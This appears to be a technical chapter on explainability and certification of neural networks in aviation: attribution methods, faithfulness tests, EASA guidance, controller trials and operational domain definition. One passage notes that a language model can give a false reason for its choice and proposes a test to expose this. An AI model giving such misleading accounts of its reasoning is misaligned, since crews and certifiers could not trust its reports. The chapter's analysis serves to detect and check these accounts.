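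Transparency is the degree to which a person can follow the model itself. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), the second of the EASA and Daedalean studies, borrows three forms of transparency from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole computation. It is decomposable if its inputs, parameters and steps each have a meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand the procedure that trained it. A deep network has a well-understood training procedure and a clear sequence of operations, but its weights are not meaningful.

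Interpretability by design means choosing a model that people can read, such as a short decision tree. Most explanation research instead adds a separate explanation to a model that nobody can read, and that explanation can describe the model incorrectly. Faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes, is therefore a concern for every method except reading the model directly.

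### Saliency maps and integrated gradients

A saliency map colours each pixel of an image according to its influence on one output. The simplest way to make one is occlusion. Engineers cover a patch of the image, run the network again and record how far the score drops. Cima and colleagues slid a rectangle of average colour across a picture of a helicopter and ran a network trained to detect aircraft on the results. In the three frames they show, the network's probability for "helicopter" was 1.00, 0.91 and 0.99. Covering a patch made little difference in these frames, but a colour scale stretched to fit such small drops can make them look large.

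Occlusion also misses cues that can replace each other. Suppose a detector can find the runway from either its painted markings or its edge lights. Covering either one alone doesn't change the detector's output, so the map shows neither as important.

Gradient saliency uses backpropagation, the algorithm that trains networks, to calculate the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel, ∂f/∂xᵢ, without running the network hundreds of times. This derivative measures how strongly a tiny change in the pixel would change the score. Two common variants are Grad-CAM, which works on a coarser internal layer, and guided backpropagation, which keeps only positive signals and so produces cleaner-looking pictures.

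A small invented example helps to compare the methods. An engine-health model computes a warning score from excess exhaust temperature, a, and vibration, b:

f = 2a + ab.

The score is 2a + ab, where a is the temperature reading and b is the vibration reading, so vibration counts only when the engine is also hot. A healthy engine has a = b = 0 and scores 0, while the engine being explained has a = b = 1 and scores 3. For the second engine, the derivatives are 2 + b = 3 for temperature and a = 1 for vibration. Occlusion, which sets each reading to zero in turn, also lowers the score by 3 for temperature and 1 for vibration. Both methods give a total of 4, one more than the score, because they count the joint term ab in full for each reading.

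A derivative also describes only the immediate neighbourhood of an input. When a detector is already almost certain, small changes to the runway's pixels barely affect its score, and their gradients can be close to zero even though the detection depends on them. Integrated gradients address this by starting from a neutral baseline x′, moving in a straight line to the actual input x, and accumulating the derivative along the way:

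IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

For the engine, both readings equal t at each point on the line from 0 to 1. Temperature's attribution is the integral of 2 + t, which is 2.5, and vibration's is the integral of t, which is 0.5. These add up to 3, the difference between the faulty engine's score and the healthy one's. Integrated gradients always add up to the difference in scores.

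Engineers often use a black image as the baseline, which can make explanations of camera-based models misleading. A pixel that is already black gets zero credit however the network uses it, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. On a night approach, the dark ground between the runway lights would appear irrelevant even if the detector relied on it.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who contributed to it jointly. Here the players are the model's n inputs, and v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in the set S have their real values and the others have baseline values. The credit for input i is

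φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

summed over every set S that does not contain i. This is the average change in output when input i joins, taken over all possible orders of joining.

Two inputs can be added in only two orders. If temperature is added first, the engine's score rises from 0 to 2, and adding vibration then raises it to 3. If vibration is added first, the score stays at 0, and adding temperature then raises it to 3. Averaged over the two orders, temperature contributes (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5 and vibration contributes (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

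These values match integrated gradients here, but the two methods can differ. For f = ab² with the same readings, integrated gradients assign 1/3 to a and 2/3 to b, while Shapley values assign 1/2 to each. Both methods also depend on the baseline. If the comparison engine were cool but already vibrating, with a = 0 and b = 1, both methods would assign the full 3 to temperature and 0 to vibration. A maintenance engineer who reads "vibration contributed 0.5" therefore needs to know which normal engine the analyst used for comparison.

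Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for every subset of inputs. A collision-avoidance network with five inputs needs 32 runs, an engine model with 30 sensors needs about a billion, and an image needs too many to compute. The software framework SHAP therefore approximates the values. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, describe Kernel SHAP as flexible but computationally demanding, and report that a gradient-based version scales to hundreds of millions of points. Correlated sensors are a separate problem because resetting only one of them to its baseline can describe an engine that cannot exist. Exhaust temperature and fuel flow, for example, usually rise together, and the model's output means little for an engine where they don't.

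*The Role of XAI in Transforming Aeronautics and Aerospace Systems* (Cantero, Galafate and colleagues, 2024) lists a study of deep networks for aircraft health management that used SHAP alongside the surrogate method LIME. The study examined the networks' accuracy, stability and consistency, but the review gives no figures. Vinuesa and colleagues describe a more telling use in aerodynamics. Researchers used SHAP to find the most important structures in a turbulent flow, then rewarded a learned controller for weakening the mechanisms that cause drag. This worked better than rewarding it for lower drag directly. A successful intervention based on an explanation is much better evidence than an expert's opinion that a map looks right, although this example concerns the design of a controller and not its certification.

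### Local surrogates and counterfactuals

A local surrogate is a simple model fitted to the network's behaviour around one input. (EASA also uses "surrogate model" for a learned replacement for a physics simulation, which is nearly the reverse.) LIME, developed by Ribeiro and colleagues in 2016, samples variations of the input, runs the network on each and fits a linear model to the answers. Cima and colleagues express the trade-off as a quantity to minimise:

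E(g) = L(f, g, π) + Ω(g).

Here L measures how much the simple model g differs from the network f, π gives more weight to variations close to the original input, and Ω penalises complexity in g, for example the number of terms. For images, LIME divides the picture into patches of similar pixels and greys out random combinations of them.

The choice of which points count as "close" can change a linear surrogate's slopes. The engine example has four combinations of readings at 0 or 1. A surrogate that weights them equally gives temperature a slope of 2.5 and vibration 0.5. If the analyst leaves out the healthy engine as too far away, the slopes become 3 and 1. Both results are valid, but a report that gives the slopes without the neighbourhood is incomplete.

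Cantero and colleagues cite work that applied LIME to anomaly detectors for spacecraft telemetry, with an explained example for each type of anomaly. They also cite efforts to explain neural networks' predictions of take-off and landing times and of incident risk in air traffic management. They give no numbers for either.

Other surrogates take the form of rules. Vidot and colleagues describe Anchors, which looks for the smallest set of features that is enough to produce the prediction, and LORE, which generates a balanced neighbourhood with a genetic algorithm and fits a decision tree to it. LORE's rules come with counterfactuals, the smallest changes that would flip the decision. Suppose the engine needs an inspection when its score is above 1.5. Lowering the temperature reading to 0.5 would remove that need, but no reduction in vibration would, because the score is still 2 at zero vibration.

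In a published LORE example, a model rated a loan applicant as a good creditor. The applicant had a loan above 836, owned their home, and had no other debtors and a "critical account" in their history. According to the counterfactuals, the model would have rated the same person a bad creditor if either the loan had been smaller or they had paid back every past loan. An engineer who saw rules like these for a landing system should recheck the data immediately, because either the model has learned something odd or the labels do not mean what everyone assumed.

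Counterfactuals work well for tables of named quantities, such as credit records or engine readings. For images, the smallest change that alters the model's output is often a faint pattern of noise that no person can see. This may expose a lack of robustness, but it does not explain why the detector found the runway. To get an explanation people can understand, engineers have to restrict the changes to meaningful ones, such as moving the sun or removing the edge lights, and they need a way to produce realistic images of the result.

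### Concepts and internal features

Pixel maps show which parts of an image influenced the model's output, but not which features of those parts mattered. A bright patch on the runway threshold might reflect the painted stripes, the colour of the concrete or the tyre marks. Concept-based methods try to separate these possibilities. The best known is testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). Engineers collect images that show a concept, such as wet tarmac, and others that do not. They record the network's internal activations for both sets and find the direction that separates them. They then calculate the fraction of runway images for which moving the activations in that direction would raise the "runway" score.

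If the fraction for "green grass beside the tarmac" were 0.95, the team would have reason to photograph desert airfields. Engineers should repeat the procedure with randomly chosen image sets, because some direction will separate almost any two small sets of images. The method covers only concepts that someone thought to test. Cima and colleagues include TCAV in their survey with its original example, the relevance of stripes to recognising a zebra.

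Researchers have also inspected networks trained to detect aircraft more directly. They displayed the 32 filters in one network's first layer, each 7 by 7 pixels, beside those of an untrained copy. Noisy patterns can indicate too little training, but clean ones do not show that training succeeded. Deeper layers are much harder to view. One layer of AlexNet, an early image network, has 384 filters, each 3 by 3 pixels and 256 channels deep. Activations, the values that a layer produces for one image, are fewer but still numerous. In one aircraft detector, an intermediate layer produced 32 maps of 128 by 128 from an image of 512 by 512 pixels.

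Engineers can also generate an image that excites a chosen part of the network as strongly as possible. Starting from noise, they look for

x₀ = argmax [g(x) − R(x)],

where g is the chosen activation or class score and R penalises unnatural images. When Cima and colleagues generated an image for "background" in one region of the picture, it still contained a small shape resembling a helicopter, because other regions had affected the optimisation. Different settings give different images, and papers usually print the ones that are easiest to interpret. A simpler alternative is to search existing data for the images that produce the highest values, but the authors remark that ordinary training and testing should already have uncovered any error found this way. They recommend these techniques as sanity checks and doubt that they supply the missing transparency.

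### Models simple enough to read

A linear model with fewer than ten meaningful variables, or a small decision tree, needs no separate explanation. A reviewer can work through it by hand, question each coefficient and check the sign of each effect against known physics. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should use such models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. A complete and faithful explanation of an opaque model would itself be a model, and the aircraft could use it in place of the original.

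Cima and colleagues leave simpler, readable models out of their study because they assume these could not perform well enough. That assumption is reasonable for finding a runway in a photograph, but less obviously so for engine health, where sensors have names and units and a readable model might lose little accuracy. Applicants should have to compare a readable model with a deep network before they claim they need the deep network. Cantero and colleagues mention an aviation example that uses fuzzy rules (if-then rules with gradual boundaries) to explain how a drone changes its route in adverse conditions.

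A model's readability also depends on its size. An engineer can easily follow a decision tree with ten branches but not one with ten thousand, even though every branch has a meaning. Similarly, an engineer can look up the advice in any entry of the original collision-avoidance table, but nobody can keep the entire table in mind.

### Maturity of each family

EASA's guidance lists several of these methods as ones applicants may use to meet its objectives. EASA calls the list illustrative because the methods particularly suit image networks, and it expects research to produce better practices.

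| Family | Maturity step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps, including integrated gradients | 3 | EASA names saliency maps as a class, without choosing among techniques |
| Shapley values | 2 | Aircraft health management |
| Local surrogates | 3 | EASA names local approximation |
| Counterfactuals | 1 | Credit decisions |
| Concept-based methods | 1 | General image recognition |
| Analysis of internal features | 3 | EASA names filter and activation displays, generated images and maximally activating inputs |
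| Readable models | 2 | Drone route adaptation |

The EASA and Daedalean study that supplied the agency's list also warns that applying these methods blindly may create unjustified confidence.

### Testing an explanation for faithfulness

The US standards institute NIST lists "explanation accuracy" among four principles for explainable AI, separately from whether the recipient finds an explanation meaningful. Vidot and colleagues discuss a system for describing birds in which a language component produced sentences to explain an image classifier's answers. Training rewarded the language component for sentences that suited the image and distinguished the class, but did not measure whether the classifier had used the features mentioned. A sentence about a red beak could therefore be true of the bird and convincing to the reader, but false about the classifier.

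In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers and drawing the maps again. A network with random weights has learned nothing about the objects in the image, so a faithful map should change substantially. In a second test, they compared the maps with those from a network trained on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. They also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which involves no learning. Cima and colleagues report that the plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed these checks, but guided backpropagation did not. Guided backpropagation was designed to make clearer pictures, but it had largely traced the outlines of objects, which a reviewer would expect to see highlighted in a picture of a runway.

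Passing this test shows only that the map depends on the weights, not that it ranks the pixels correctly. To check the ranking, engineers use deletion tests. They remove the supposedly most important inputs first and see whether the score falls faster than when they remove inputs at random. In the engine example, deleting temperature lowers the score from 3 to 0, while deleting vibration lowers it only to 2, which confirms the order. Fong and Vedaldi, whose method Vidot and colleagues describe, search for the smallest region that lowers the score when disturbed. They treat the explanation as a rule that predicts the model's answers, so they can measure its faithfulness by how often the rule and the model disagree.

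The weakness of deletion on images is that something has to replace the deleted pixels. A grey rectangle in the middle of an approach photograph is unlike anything in the training data, and a runway detector may well respond to its straight edges. The score then depends on the patch as well as the missing pixels. Fong and Vedaldi use blur and noise to imitate natural effects, which only reduces the problem. Engineers could also delete the same regions from the training images and retrain, but they would then be testing a different network from the one used in flight.

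A third check, whether several methods agree, is weaker than it seems. For the engine, occlusion and the gradient assign 3 and 1, while integrated gradients and Shapley values assign 2.5 and 0.5. All four methods are correct, because they measure different things. Agreement can be equally uninformative, because methods that use the same gradients or unrealistic baseline can fail together. If two methods rank the inputs differently, an engineer should find out why before showing either result to an authority.

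The field still lacks an accepted standard for testing explanations. Vinuesa and colleagues wrote in 2026 that explanations can be illusory, and that researchers still need frameworks to assess whether explanations capture real causes, stay stable under small disturbances and hold at different scales. An applicant therefore has to propose its own tests and pass marks, preferably before producing any maps.

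### Does certification need explanation?

The argument that assurance requires explanation has three premises: behaviour that nobody can explain may hide faults, explanations reveal those faults, and no other evidence does. Vinuesa and colleagues make a broad case of this kind, calling for a move from "trust by performance" to "trust by understanding". They say explanations would show whether a model respects known physics, how it responds to extreme conditions and where its reasoning becomes inconsistent. They compare this to structural inspection, which shows why a part behaves as it does, not just how well it has performed so far.

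Cima and colleagues show an aircraft detector labelling a traffic cone as a helicopter. Its training data included pictures of the Robinson R66, whose rotor rests on a part with a similar triangular shape. The network had learned to treat a triangle as evidence of a helicopter without being designed to, and its accuracy on ordinary traffic images would not have revealed this.

The second premise is true of some faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell huskies from wolves, and a LIME map showed that it was relying on snow in the background. But anyone watching the display could see that the cone was mislabelled, and the rotor mast was a candidate reason. Engineers could test that reason by covering the mast in some training images, retraining, and checking whether the network still mislabelled cones. A saliency map highlighting the cone labelled "helicopter" would only have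 confirmed where the error was. Similarly, if a detector mistook a taxiway for the runway, its map could highlight the taxiway and look correct to a reviewer who did not know the airport.

The third premise is the weakest. Critics of explainability hold that behavioural evidence is enough. If the test images represent the operational design domain (ODD), a harmful shortcut will raise the error rate, and a shortcut that never raises the error rate does no harm. Authorities already license pilots largely on this basis, after training and examinations and without an account of what happens in their brains. Cima and colleagues go further and argue that learning assurance is itself an explanation of the whole system. The data, the development process and the mathematics of generalisation together show why the model should work, and in their view this is a stronger general account than anyone has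 of complex human decisions. (Daedalean, which co-wrote the study, makes detectors of this kind.)

They also point out that better data management would have prevented the best-known shortcuts. In a folk tale among researchers, a tank detector learned to recognise the time of day because the photographs with and without tanks were taken at different hours. Checking whether tanks appeared equally often at every hour would have revealed the problem without anyone having to look inside the network.

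However, such checks cover only the variables someone thought of. Suppose a company photographs 40 European runways, all with green grass beside them, and uses 30 for training and 10 for testing. A detector that relies on the grass will do well on the test, and a table of weather, distance and daylight will not reveal the gap if nobody listed vegetation. A saliency map that repeatedly highlights the grass might reveal it. Rare errors are a second reason to use these maps. A weakness that causes one failure in 100,000 approaches will probably not appear among 10,000 test images, but a map may show the detector relying on the wrong feature even in ordinary images.

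In both cases, the explanation suggests a fault and another kind of evidence confirms it. The team edits the grass out of its images or flies to a desert airfield, and counts the misses. An unfaithful map does little harm when it raises a false alarm, because the follow-up test exposes it. It is more dangerous when it hides a fault, because a reviewer who sees the runway highlighted may relax, ask for fewer images or accept a less thorough test report. Cima and colleagues warn of this confirmation bias and want requirements set in advance.

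Explanations can therefore support two of EASA's three goals for them, strengthening the link between inputs and outputs, and detecting residual bias. They cannot establish the third, the absence of unintended behaviour. Even if a team inspects 500 maps and finds nothing wrong, the next image may trigger a response that none of the earlier images did. Formal proof, a different kind of evidence, can sometimes rule out a precisely stated fault in a small network.

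Before relying on a structural inspection technique, engineers measure how often it finds cracks of a given size in test pieces known to contain them. A manufacturer could make explanations more useful by testing them in the same way, training detectors with deliberate shortcuts and recording how often reviewers spot them. Suppose a detector has a 20 per cent chance of containing a shortcut, and reviewers find 80 per cent of those planted and never raise a false alarm. After a clean review, the chance that a shortcut remains is (0.2 × 0.2)/(0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8), or about 5 per cent. That result would justify the reviewers' time, but it would apply only to faults like the planted ones and would not provide a failure rate for the hazard analysis.

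## Explaining outputs to pilots and controllers

A pilot or controller, unlike an engineer reviewing a model, has to decide whether to follow a particular output, often while doing something else. Operational explainability is information on how a system reached its result, given to the pilot or controller in time to use it. EASA says control-room supervisors and maintenance engineers may also need it.

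The need for explanations depends on the system's EASA AI Level. At Level 1A, where the system only enhances a person's perception, EASA considers the existing rules for display design sufficient. A runway detector that draws a box on a screen would therefore need no special explanation for the crew. The need begins at Level 1B, where the system recommends a decision, and ends at Level 3B, where no human supervises the system.

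### What EASA asks for

The applicant first works out what needs explaining for each output that matters to the user's task. EASA sets objectives for five attributes of the explanation, and two more for warnings. The examples in the table are for a hypothetical system that recommends an alternative airport when weather closes the destination.

| Attribute | What the applicant should do | Example |
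|---|---|---|
| Understandability | Present the explanation clearly and unambiguously | "Runway too short when wet", not "suitability 0.31" |
| Relevance | Include what the user needs to judge whether the advice is appropriate | Fuel on arrival, and the source of the weather report |
| Level of detail | Match it to the task, the situation, the user's expertise and their trust in the system | One line during a busy descent, a full comparison in cruise |
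| Timing | Decide when the explanation appears, and offer more on request | Reasons appear before the crew commits to the diversion |
| Validity | Ensure that the explanation is valid | If the display cites crosswind, crosswind did affect the choice |
| Warning | Tell users about unsafe operating conditions in time to act, and train them to respond | "No runway data for this airport" |

Validity, the operational counterpart of faithfulness, is the least developed of the five. EASA gives it one sentence and suggests no means of compliance, although an explanation that is clear, relevant and timely but false does more harm than no explanation.

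In its objective on the level of detail, EASA suggests that users who trust the system may accept a shorter explanation, and that the system could adjust the detail to the context. But a system that shortened its explanations as trust grew would give users less information when they were least inclined to check its outputs.

### Thirty seconds before a collision

Suppose two aircraft are five nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots, so they will meet in 30 seconds. A collision-avoidance network advises one pilot to turn sharply left, and the turn must begin within five seconds to leave a safe margin. The pilot hears "turn left", glances at the other aircraft's symbol, and begins the turn after four seconds.

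Now suppose the display also shows how much each of the network's five inputs contributed to the advice, as Shapley values. The pilot needs about ten seconds to read five labels and five numbers, and a few more to recall which baseline encounter they refer to. If the pilot turns after 15 seconds, the aircraft are only two and a half miles apart. The pilot also can't determine from "bearing contributed 0.22" whether turning left is safe.

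An engineer can learn a lot from the same values. For example, if they attribute almost none of the network's output to the intruder's speed across 10,000 simulated encounters, the network may not be using an input it needs.

EASA accepts that a real-time explanation doesn't benefit the user when time is critical. It relies instead on what pilots learn beforehand, which it calls latent explainability. A pilot who has practised with the network knows when it tends to advise a turn and which encounters it handles badly, and can interpret an alert without reading anything. The full explanation can wait until after landing. For slower actions, EASA wants the crew to be informed beforehand. For example, if a system can lower the landing gear, the crew should know before it does so, because the extra drag changes how the aircraft flies.

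### Trials with air traffic controllers

Controllers usually have minutes rather than seconds to resolve a conflict (two aircraft on course to pass too close to each other), so explanations should have a better chance of helping them. Three projects in SESAR, the European air traffic management research programme, have tested this.

For the first, MAHALO, *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (Westin, Borst and colleagues) analysed data from 18 controllers in Italy and 14 in Sweden. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Weeks later, they supervised an automated agent through 18 short runs and accepted or changed the heading it advised. The advice came from a model of the controller's own habits, a model of the group's habits, or an optimiser that ignored both. The controller saw either the proposed heading alone, the heading with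 a diagram of safe and unsafe headings and speeds, or the heading and diagram with a written reason that included the distance at which the two aircraft would pass.

More explanation had no significant overall effect on any measure, including acceptance, agreement, understanding, workload and response time. The data leaned towards a negative effect. The source of the advice mattered more, but not consistently. In one Italian scenario, controllers agreed most with the optimiser, and in one Swedish scenario they agreed least with it. Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes advice more acceptable, which is a generous reading of these results. The researchers also had too little data to train the personal models, so they built them by hand from patterns in each controller's solutions.

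The passing distance explains some of the inconsistency. The optimiser aimed for about 7 nautical miles in Italy and 10.5 in Sweden, against a typical legal minimum of 5, and controllers have their own preferred distances. With the fullest explanation in the second Italian scenario, controllers whose usual margin was close to the optimiser's typically left its distance unchanged. The others, having been shown what they disagreed with, changed it by a median of 2.57 miles. A fall in acceptance is not necessarily a failure, because an explanation works if it leads controllers to reject advice they have good reason to dislike.

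*Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, an earlier MAHALO paper, sorts systems by whether they match the controller's approach and whether they explain their advice. It calls a system that does both "perfect AI", which does "the right thing". But advice that matches a controller's habits can still be wrong, and the controller is least likely to question such advice.

ARTIMATION compared three displays of the same advice. Hurter, Degas and colleagues, in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (2024), recruited 11 experts, most of them instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training. (The abstract swaps the two numbers.) The advice came from a genetic algorithm, which improves candidate solutions over many generations, so this trial did not test a learned model either. The "black box" display showed only the recommended routes and instructions.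 A heat map added the safe and dangerous areas the algorithm had explored. A storyboard showed the solution step by step, with an alternative and the latest moment to act.

Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied one display for 30 to 60 seconds, drew their own solution and answered questions. They found the black box significantly more acceptable than either of the other displays, and significantly easier to understand than the storyboard. Stated trust did not differ significantly between displays. Students trusted the advice more than experts did, whichever display they saw. In interviews, all 11 experts preferred the black box, mainly because it let them decide faster. Its resemblance to the tools they already used may also have helped.

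Electrical recordings of brain activity suggested a different order, with experts responding more favourably to the storyboard, but the difference was not statistically significant. The interviews are more useful for design. Controllers worried that the heat map would hide important information on the radar, and that studying explanations would add to their workload and distract them from other traffic. They thought detailed displays would be more useful in planning and training.

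The third project, TAPAS, reached a similar view after first reporting the opposite. After trials in flow management, where staff balance traffic against capacity well before aircraft arrive, the SESAR Joint Undertaking reported that explainability was key to trust and acceptance. The project then turned to conflict resolution, and its concluding slides, the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Explainability and Trust*, rank trust above explanations for operators. The slides describe many decisions as self-explanatory or too complex to explain in real time, and place explanations mainly in certification and training. The change is consistent with the shorter time available for resolving conflicts, but these are the project's own conclusions and are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

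Newer British work is more encouraging about simple displays. Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, asked controllers to think aloud while watching two agents direct simulated traffic. One agent followed rules and the other optimised plans for many aircraft together. For a chosen aircraft, the display highlighted the other traffic that had constrained the agent's decision. Controllers could see that the rule-based agent was reacting to one aircraft catching up with another at 12 knots, a speed difference they called "basically nothing". The display also showed the optimiser's complete plans, which controllers valued but found harder to interpret.

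The controllers' trust depended on whether the agent controlled traffic competently, and it fell each time they saw the same mistake. These preliminary findings come from observation without a comparison group, but they show controllers using an explanation to diagnose a specific fault.

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a display that lets instructors and controllers replay an agent's decisions step by step. The display's designers intend the full replay for validation and training, and consider that much detail an unnecessary burden in routine work.

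### Over-trust and under-trust

The MAHALO and ARTIMATION trials measured whether controllers accepted or liked the advice, but not whether they relied on it correctly. To measure that, researchers need to include some advice they know is wrong, and all of the advice in these trials was meant to work.

Trust is an attitude, distinct from reliance, which is what a person does. People who trust a system too much follow its wrong advice, while those who trust it too little reject good advice or, as EASA warns, switch the system off. In ARTIMATION, students were more likely than experts to doubt their own solution when the system proposed another. Such doubt is healthy if the system is right, but otherwise it puts them at risk of following wrong advice.

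Suppose controllers receive 100 advisories, of which 90 are good and 10 would bring two aircraft too close together. The invented results below compare a plain display with one that adds an explanation.

| | Plain display | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Good advisories accepted | 72 of 90 | 85 of 90 |
| Bad advisories accepted | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Correct decisions | 78 of 100 | 87 of 100 |

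The explanation raises the number of accepted advisories from 76 to 93 and the number of correct decisions by nine, and a questionnaire would probably show higher trust as well. But controllers now accept twice as many dangerous advisories and are worse at telling good advice from bad. With the plain display, they accepted 80 per cent of the good advisories and 40 per cent of the bad, a gap of 40 points. The explanation narrows this gap to 14 points. A trial should therefore report the acceptance rates for good and bad advisories separately.

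*Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (2024) describes an experiment in which an AI recommends trajectories and fails under predictable conditions. This design let the researchers check whether participants noticed inaccurate suggestions and learned when to expect them. Pilots benefit more from knowing when a system fails than from distrusting it in general.

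Researchers can also ask participants to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, then count how often they switch from wrong to right and from right to wrong. To measure stated trust, researchers can ask participants how many of the next 100 advisories they expect to be good. If 90 are good, a controller who answered 99 over-trusts the system, and one who answered 60 under-trusts it.

In these tests, researchers have to plant errors far more often than they would occur naturally. If a system errs once in 10,000 advisories, showing participants ten natural errors would take about 100,000 trials. The frequent planted errors keep participants alert, so over-trust measured in a two-hour session may be much lower than over-trust after a year of uneventful use.

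### Cockpit aids and language models

Crews have more time to use explanations when a decision can take several minutes, such as choosing a diversion airport. Kairós Aeroespacial is developing FOR-DEC AI for such decisions. The name comes from a procedure crews already use: facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check. According to AVweb, the system helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty, and it was among ten finalists in a competition EASA held in September 2026. Kairós intends crews to be able to trace the system's reasoning and leaves the decision to the pilot. These are the developer's aims, not trial results, so they do not support a maturity grade.

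Systems built on large language models could explain themselves in ordinary sentences and answer follow-up questions. EASA's draft Issue 03 brings such models into scope under strict limits on criticality, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*. But fluent explanations make validity harder to judge, because a model can write "I rejected this airport because of the crosswind" even if the crosswind played no part in its choice.

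When a language model's output gives wind as the reason for rejecting an airport, engineers can test that explanation by running the system again with calm wind and everything else unchanged. If the system still rejects the airport, the stated reason was at best incomplete. A safer design would let conventional software calculate fuel and landing distance and use the language model only to phrase the results. The crew could then check each figure against its source.

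### Maturity of displays and explanations

| Method | Maturity step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Training users in how the system behaves | 3 | EASA lists it as explanation before operation |
| More detail on request or after the event | 3 | EASA lists both |
| Naming the factors and data sources behind an output | 3 | EASA lists them as possible content |
| Warning of unsafe operating conditions | 3 | EASA sets an objective for it |
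| Highlighted relevant aircraft and displayed plans | 2 | Procter and colleagues |
| Diagram of safe headings, with or without text | 2 | Westin and colleagues |
| Heat map and storyboard | 2 | Hurter and colleagues |

The entries at step 3 are general principles, and an applicant would still have to test its own screens with the people who will use them.

### Do crews need reasons or limits?

The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, wants humans to remain the sole decision-makers. In *Navigating the Runway*, an article from the aviation training publisher Halldale, the ECA calls "black box" systems unsuitable for safety functions if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. It wants systems to be open to scrutiny, especially after a failure, and certified to the same standards as any other system. Taken literally, this position would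 exclude any deep network, including the runway detector.

The opposing view is that tested reliability and clear limits serve a crew better than explanations. Pilots already act on alerts without following the calculation behind them, and the controllers in ARTIMATION preferred the display that explained least. But in a conventional alerting system, someone can trace the calculation even if the pilot cannot. The ECA's demand is partly about investigators and certifiers, and trials of which displays controllers prefer do not address that part.

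For the crew, the disagreement is about what a person needs to have real authority over a decision. A pilot can learn from a tested error rate how often the detector is wrong, but not whether it is wrong on this approach. A reason for the detector's output might help the pilot judge that, if it is faithful and the pilot has time to read it. An independent check, such as the satellite position or a look out of the window, often gives a better answer sooner. The case for giving reasons is strongest for slow decisions that rest on facts the crew can verify, such as fuel and weather, and weakest for a collision alert.

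Both sides have reason to want a warning when a system leaves its operational design domain (ODD). The ECA fears that a system beyond its limits will stop producing output or give an unfounded answer without any warning. Clear limits are also useless to a crew that cannot tell when the system has crossed them. A pilot can act on an alert such as "runway detection unavailable" in a second or two.

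## Defining the operating domain and showing that the data cover it

Engineers need a written description of the limits of a runway detector's operational design domain (ODD) before they can build a warning that the detector has left it. Developers also need that description to decide which images to collect, and an authority needs it to judge the test results. EASA's guidance anticipates "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set", with the necessary completeness and representativeness, but does not specify how to measure either one.

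### From the system's domain to the constituent's

In EASA's terms, the operational domain (OD) is the conditions in which the whole system must work, while the operational design domain (ODD) applies only to the AI/ML constituent. The car industry, where the term originated, uses ODD for the whole driving system, so a car maker's ODD corresponds to EASA's OD.

In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) propose a procedure for deriving the operating domain of a learned constituent from that of the whole system (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026). The procedure starts with the users and their tasks. Engineers then list the operating conditions in a table, giving each a range and marking it as included or excluded. Next they divide the system into functions and decide which of these the learned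 constituent will perform. They keep the conditions that affect the constituent and convert them into quantities it receives. Finally, they add the properties of the sensors and the expected distribution of each parameter.

One example is a collision-avoidance system that operates between 10,000 and 66,000 feet. The network that advises climbs and descents does not receive the absolute altitude, so its operational design domain (ODD) includes the height difference between the two aircraft instead. The ODD also omits terrain, because another system on the aircraft warns of it.

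The conversion is harder for a camera. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) covers it for a runway detector. Weather becomes contrast and brightness, and the aircraft's position becomes the runway's location and shape in the image. Suppose the camera has a 60-degree field of view and produces images 1,024 pixels wide. From 6 kilometres away on a 3-degree glide path, a runway 45 metres wide and 3 kilometres long appears about 7 pixels wide and 16 pixels tall. At 280 metres it is over 140 pixels wide. Halving the resolution would reduce the runway's width at 6 kilometres to three or four pixels, so the ODD has to specify the camera as well as the distance.

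A small ODD for the detector could look like this. The distance and angle ranges come from *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023), and the other entries are illustrative.

| Parameter | Included | Excluded | Expected distribution | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the aiming point, 300 m past the runway threshold | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles | Nearer or farther | Even along the approach | Satellite position |
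| Glide-path angle | 2.2° to 3.8° | Shallower or steeper | Clustered around 3° | Satellite position |
| Light | Daylight and dusk | Night | 90% daylight, 10% dusk | Clock and position of the sun |
| Visibility | 6 km or more | Less than 6 km | Weather records of the airports served | Airport weather report |
| Runway markings | Visible stripes at the threshold | No stripes, or stripes under snow | Share of each type at those airports | Airport database and image review |
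| Camera faults | Slight blur, a few dead pixels | Blocked or iced lens | Service records of the camera | Camera self-test |

The rows depend on one another. For example, a detector that must find the runway from 3 nautical miles (5.6 kilometres) cannot work in 5-kilometre visibility. Designers still have to consider excluded conditions, because the system has to stop using the detector when they occur.

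Limitations in the data sometimes change the operating domain. Cappi and colleagues first generated images with Google Earth Studio, which could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes, so they restricted the system to clear daylight. This keeps the ODD within what the data cover, but it also excludes the conditions in which pilots most need help. An applicant should record which limits come from the operation and which from the image generator.

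### Completeness and representativeness

A data set is complete to the extent that it covers the ODD according to stated criteria. Cappi and colleagues call a data set representative if it covers the full range of each parameter and follows the distribution specified for that parameter.

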